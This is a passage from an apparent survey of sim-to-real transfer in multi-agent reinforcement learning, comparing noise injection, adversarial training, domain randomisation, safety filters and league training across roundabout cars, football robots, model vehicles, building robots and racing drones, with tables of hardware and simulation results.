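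The comparison with Gaussian noise is also uneven. The adversary could change an acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s², while the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, so it exceeded that limit about 84% of the time. The policy in the "both" row slowed the western group far more than necessary, much as wide randomisation ranges made the Duckietown robots slow, so weaker noise might have worked better.

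Each condition had only one policy, so a lucky or unlucky training run could change the ranking. An earlier experiment on the same roundabout, reported in *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2019), shows how much this might matter. It compared a policy trained without noise with one trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on observations and actions. The cars trained without noise did collide this time, sometimes in pile-ups, and often mistimed the merge, while those trained with noise drove without incident. Average travel times were 15.71 seconds for the baseline, 15.68 for the policy trained without noise and 14.81 for the one trained with it, based on three trials of each learned policy and one baseline trial.

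Differences in traffic may explain why training without noise led to crashes in one experiment but not in the other. Jang and colleagues always trained with four cars from the west and three from the north, whereas Chalaki and colleagues drew new group sizes for every episode, which is a mild form of domain randomisation. Chalaki and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm, a revised reward and stronger brakes. Both studies had only one policy per condition, so the difference could also reasonably be due to chance.

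### What the simulator leaves out

An adversary in a simulator can only use what the simulator contains. Pinto and colleagues argued that an extra force can stand in for many modelling errors, but this works only if the adversary can apply a large enough force. In the later roundabout simulator, a step lasts one second and accelerations range from −3 to 1 m/s². If a car switches from full acceleration to full braking one step late, its acceleration is wrong by 4 m/s² during that step, which is 40 times what the adversary could add.

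Raising the cap to 4 m/s² would cover the late car but could make the adversary too strong for the policy to learn anything. A designer who expects delays therefore does better to include them in the simulator and vary them at random or with an adversary.

Many other effects are harder to build in. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulators rarely model batteries. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a robot can have less torque than expected just when it tries to accelerate hard. Simulators also often treat contact as rigid bodies touching at points, while real materials deform and alternate between sticking and slipping.

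Policies can also learn to exploit a simulator's simplifications. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the reward did not count cars that had not yet entered the simulated road. Without penalties for very low speeds, the policy learned to block one entrance so that traffic on the other route could go fast. An adversary that perturbs readings and accelerations cannot correct this, because the reward still leaves out the waiting cars.

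In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained two humanoid football robots in a very simple simulator that represents each robot as a moving rectangle. The simulated ball rolls away from a robot in a predictable direction, but a real ball bounces erratically off a robot's feet. Labiosa and Hanna therefore added random noise to the ball's motion whenever a robot pushed it.

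The physical robots scored in 50 of 60 trials after this training, but in only 17 of 60 when trained without the noise. Without it, they learned to push the ball towards the goal and rarely kicked it, because pushing was perfectly reliable in the simulator.

By contrast, adding noise to the robots' observations lowered the average success rate in a more realistic simulator from 88% to 52%. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the robots' own software already located the ball well enough, so the noise only made the task harder to learn. Randomisation evidently has to target the quantities that the simulator models inaccurately.

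Some deliberate errors in training also helped. The training robots were about four times the size of the real ones, which probably taught them to stay farther apart. When the training robots were the correct size, the physical pair scored in 31 of 60 trials.

### The same policies at three levels of realism

*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* measures how a team's performance changes as its environment becomes more realistic. The researchers trained policies with MAPPO for four simulated cars at an intersection. They then tested the policies with three cars on a larger map with motorway loops and slip roads, first in the training simulator, then in a digital twin of the laboratory, and finally on physical 1:18-scale cars. In each setting, they did 27 runs of 18 seconds, using three separately trained policies and three sets of starting positions and running each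 combination three times.

| Level | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance outside the lane per 100 m | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 46.0 m | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 38.8 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Physical cars | 4.49 | 41.1 m | 0.73 m/s |

Three cars together cover about 40 metres in an 18-second run, so the physical team had nearly two collisions per run. In the training simulator, the team had about one collision every seven runs.

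The digital twin differs from the training simulator in two main ways. Its vehicle model is fitted to recordings of the real cars and includes imperfect sensors and motors. It also has an extra control layer that turns the policy's outputs into a short planned path and steers the car along it, whereas the training simulator applies the outputs directly. The researchers credit this layer with smoothing the driving, which would explain why the cars kept to their lanes better in the twin than in the training simulator. The twin introduces the layer and the imperfections together, so either or both could have caused the rise in collisions.

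The physical cars use the same control layer as the twin, so the increase from 2.10 to 4.49 comes from what the twin does not reproduce. The researchers point to sensor noise, slow actuators and communication delays. Results varied a lot between runs, and if all 27 runs are treated as independent, the difference is slightly less than two standard errors. The increase from the training simulator to the twin is clearer, at almost three standard errors.

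The laboratory has 20 cars, but the benchmark uses only three because, in preliminary tests with five, the cars collided so often that people had to keep intervening. Three cars form three pairs that can collide and five form ten, so the sim-to-real gap measured with three cars is probably smaller than it would be for a larger team.

Even in the training simulator, these policies also drove nearly half their distance partly outside the lane. The benchmark includes no policies trained with domain randomisation or an adversary, so it measures the gap but does not test whether either method reduces it.

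### Starting from unfamiliar states

In most simulators, agents act in synchronised steps. On hardware, one robot may still be turning when another has finished moving forward, which puts the team in states that never occurred in training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, using small robots that carry blocks and folding ramps to build structures. A robot takes about a second to move one block length from a standstill, but less if it is already moving.

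Their method, out-of-distribution state initialisation, lets training begin from such states:

1. Train the team in a fast simulator where all robots finish their actions together.
2. Run the trained team in a slower, more realistic simulator or on hardware, where they do not, and record what happens.
3. Take starting states from these recordings.
4. Train the team again in the fast simulator from those states.

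Zhao and colleagues needed only three recordings, which they cut into five segments each to get 15 starting states. This addresses the weakness that Li and colleagues found in their resilience tests.

The comparison also included domain randomisation, which replaced 30% of the robots' actions with "stop". The table shows percentage success rates for two tasks. In the building task, the robots cooperate to spell out letters. In the competition, two teams build at once with enough blocks for only one, and a trial succeeds if either team finishes.

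| Training | Building, fast simulator | Building, realistic simulator | Competition, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 47 | 43 |
| Domain randomisation | 90 | 50 | 47 |
| Unfamiliar starting states | 98 | 67 | 53 |
| Both | 99 | 77 | 67 |

The last two columns come from the second simulator, although Zhao and colleagues call this a sim-to-real comparison. They also ran the policies on physical robots but report no success rates for those runs. Each figure in the two columns is based on 30 episodes. Training with unfamiliar starting states led to 20 successes, against 14 with ordinary training, and that difference could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23 successes with both methods.

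The starting states also came from the simulator used for the test, so this method had information that domain randomisation lacked. That advantage is fair in practice if the designer can make a few recordings on the real robots, but transfer that uses those recordings is no longer zero-shot.

### Making each action have the same effect

A designer can also try to make the hardware behave like the simulator. *IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for two ground vehicles. The policy picks from a short list of actions such as "ahead 0.2 m" or "turn left 0.15 radians". A feedback controller on each vehicle then measures and corrects the vehicle's movement until it matches the chosen action, whatever the friction or the state of the motors.

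A second mechanism synchronises the vehicles. Each vehicle reports when it is ready, and one of them, the coordinator, waits for all the reports before it signals all the vehicles to act. Training also takes place in many different room layouts.

Liu and colleagues bound the loss of performance on hardware. Suppose the same joint action from the same state leads to real and simulated next states that differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average, and the value of a state changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance. If the rewards are the same in both, then

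$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \leq \frac{\gamma L_V\, \epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Each step adds an error of at most $\gamma L_V \epsilon$, and the discounted errors add up to the fraction on the right. When commanded to move 0.2 m, vehicles using IDEA moved 0.194 m on average, while those trained with domain randomisation moved 0.134 m. These average shortfalls of 6 mm and 66 mm would make the bound about 11 times tighter for IDEA if nothing else changed.

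The hardware tests had four tasks: reaching random goals, crossing a field of obstacles, passing one at a time through a narrow gate, and finding a way through a maze. Each method had ten runs per task. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) and the hybrid internal model (HIM) infer the physics from recent experience.

| Method | Collisions in 40 runs | Timeouts in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 9 | 17 |
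| RMA | 6 | 13 |
| HIM | 7 | 13 |
| IDEA | 0 | 4 |

Most of the failures were timeouts, and short steps may explain many of them. A vehicle that covers 0.134 m when it should cover 0.2 m needs about 1.5 times as many steps to reach its goal. The other methods apparently ran without the feedback controller, so the comparison does not show that domain randomisation is a poor training method. A team trained with domain randomisation and given the same controller might do much better, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

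Liu and colleagues also did not test the controller without the synchronisation. With the other methods, the average gap between the two vehicles finishing a task was up to 11.5 steps, compared with zero for IDEA. But the researchers acknowledge that waiting for the slowest vehicle made the tasks take longer. It also means that a broken or hostile vehicle could stop the whole team by never reporting that it was ready.

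### Robust training with a safety filter

*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) combined worst-case training with a filter that checks every action before a car carries it out. Three cars learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, exchanging information that always arrived one time step late. During training, another network estimated the worst return that could follow from an error in what a car observed, and the policy learned to raise that estimate as well as the ordinary return. Smith and colleagues then ran the policy on 1:10-scale cars.

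The filter is a control barrier function, a formula that stays at or above zero as long as the car is safe. For a car following another, it is

$$h = x_{\text{ahead}} - x_{\text{own}} - c\,v_{\text{own}} - \Delta$$

where $x$ is position along the road, $v_{\text{own}}$ is the following car's speed, and $c$ and $\Delta$ set the safety margin. With $c = 0.5$ s and $\Delta = 0.3$ m, for example, a car driving at 2 m/s has to stay at least 1.3 m behind the one ahead. If a planned action would let $h$ fall too fast, the filter replaces it with the closest control command that does not. If no safe command exists, the car makes an emergency stop.

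Smith and colleagues tested the cars on a three-lane road and a two-lane oval, with zero, one or two obstacles. The collision counts were the same on both tracks:

| Version | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the filter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Without communication | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The full system took about 8 to 9% longer on the three-lane road than the version without the filter, and 15% longer on the oval.

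These counts are stronger evidence for the filter than for worst-case training, because every car in the hardware test had trained with the worst-case method. In simulation, where the two can be separated, cars without the filter had 42 collisions over 50 episodes after worst-case training and 45 after ordinary training, a difference small enough to be chance. The full system, which includes the filter, had no collisions.

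The filter alone was not enough, because a version with the filter but no communication delay still had 28 collisions. Presumably those cars trained without the delay and then encountered it in the test, since up-to-date information should otherwise make driving easier. If so, the result is further evidence for building known delays into the simulator.

The filter's guarantee is also limited because its formula covers only the car directly ahead and relies on positions that may be old or false. A hostile car could still cause a crash by swerving in from the side or broadcasting a forged position.

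### Racing drones against other racers

The strongest hardware results come from drone racing. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* combined the narrow randomisation ranges described earlier with training against a varied league of opponents, and the drones reached 22 m/s.

In 75% of cases, the opponents were earlier versions of the learning policy, with recent versions more likely to be chosen. The rest came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 came from groups of drones that had learned together. The simulator also included an approximate model of downwash, the air that a drone pushes down onto any drone below it.

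The physical races were three laps through seven gates. The human pilot was Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national champion. The table shows how much of the race each side completed on average before a crash:

| Race | Number of races | Learned policy | Human champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four learned drones | 3 | 91% | – |
| One learned drone against the champion | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three learned drones against the champion | 4 | 92% | 58% |

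Flying alone, the policy and the champion both finished every trial, with best times of 16.07 and 17.11 seconds respectively. The champion crashed mostly when he was behind and took greater risks to catch up. He also had less information, because he relied on onboard video while a motion-capture system gave the policy the position and velocity of every drone.

The evidence that training against varied opponents made the policy safer comes from simulation. When copies of one policy raced each other in groups of up to eight, the average crash rate was 23% for policies trained in a league and 78% for policies trained alone. Policies trained alone are a weak baseline for safety, because identical copies choose the same line and usually collide at the first gate.

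Drones that learned together in fixed groups of four are a closer comparison. They avoided their training partners almost perfectly, but completed only about 60% of the race when each policy flew against copies of itself. They had learned one another's racing lines, as the Overcooked agents had learned their partners' habits. Drones trained in a league did better, though their completion rate also fell, to 56%, when eight drones raced.

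The study did not include a version trained without domain randomisation, so it is unknown how much randomisation contributed to the successful transfer, although the earlier tests with single racing drones suggest that it mattered.

### Hostile participants on hardware

Among these experiments, only the craft robots faced a physical opponent that gained directly from their failure, because their competition is zero-sum. The two teams trained in turns, with the leading team frozen until the other caught up. In the physical experiment, one robot drove into the other team's area and raised a block to stop that team from finishing its structure. Zhao and colleagues present this as an example of learned strategy and do not measure how well the obstructed team coped. The obstruction was also not a new attack, since the teams had trained against each other.

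The racing drones had real rivals, but a rival that caused a crash would usually have ended its own race too. The learned drones were also penalised for collisions and for flying too close. An opponent designed to bring down another drone, even by destroying itself, would behave very differently.

The other tests had no hostile participant. The adversary at the roundabout existed only in training, as did the one that chose the physics in the two-drone transport study. The football robots faced at most a stationary defender, and Labiosa and Hanna leave adversarial agents to future work. None of these experiments included a physical robot or vehicle that worked against its own team, although model cars would make such a test fairly cheap. Researchers could train a hostile driver in simulation using Gleave and colleagues' method, then load it onto one of the cars.
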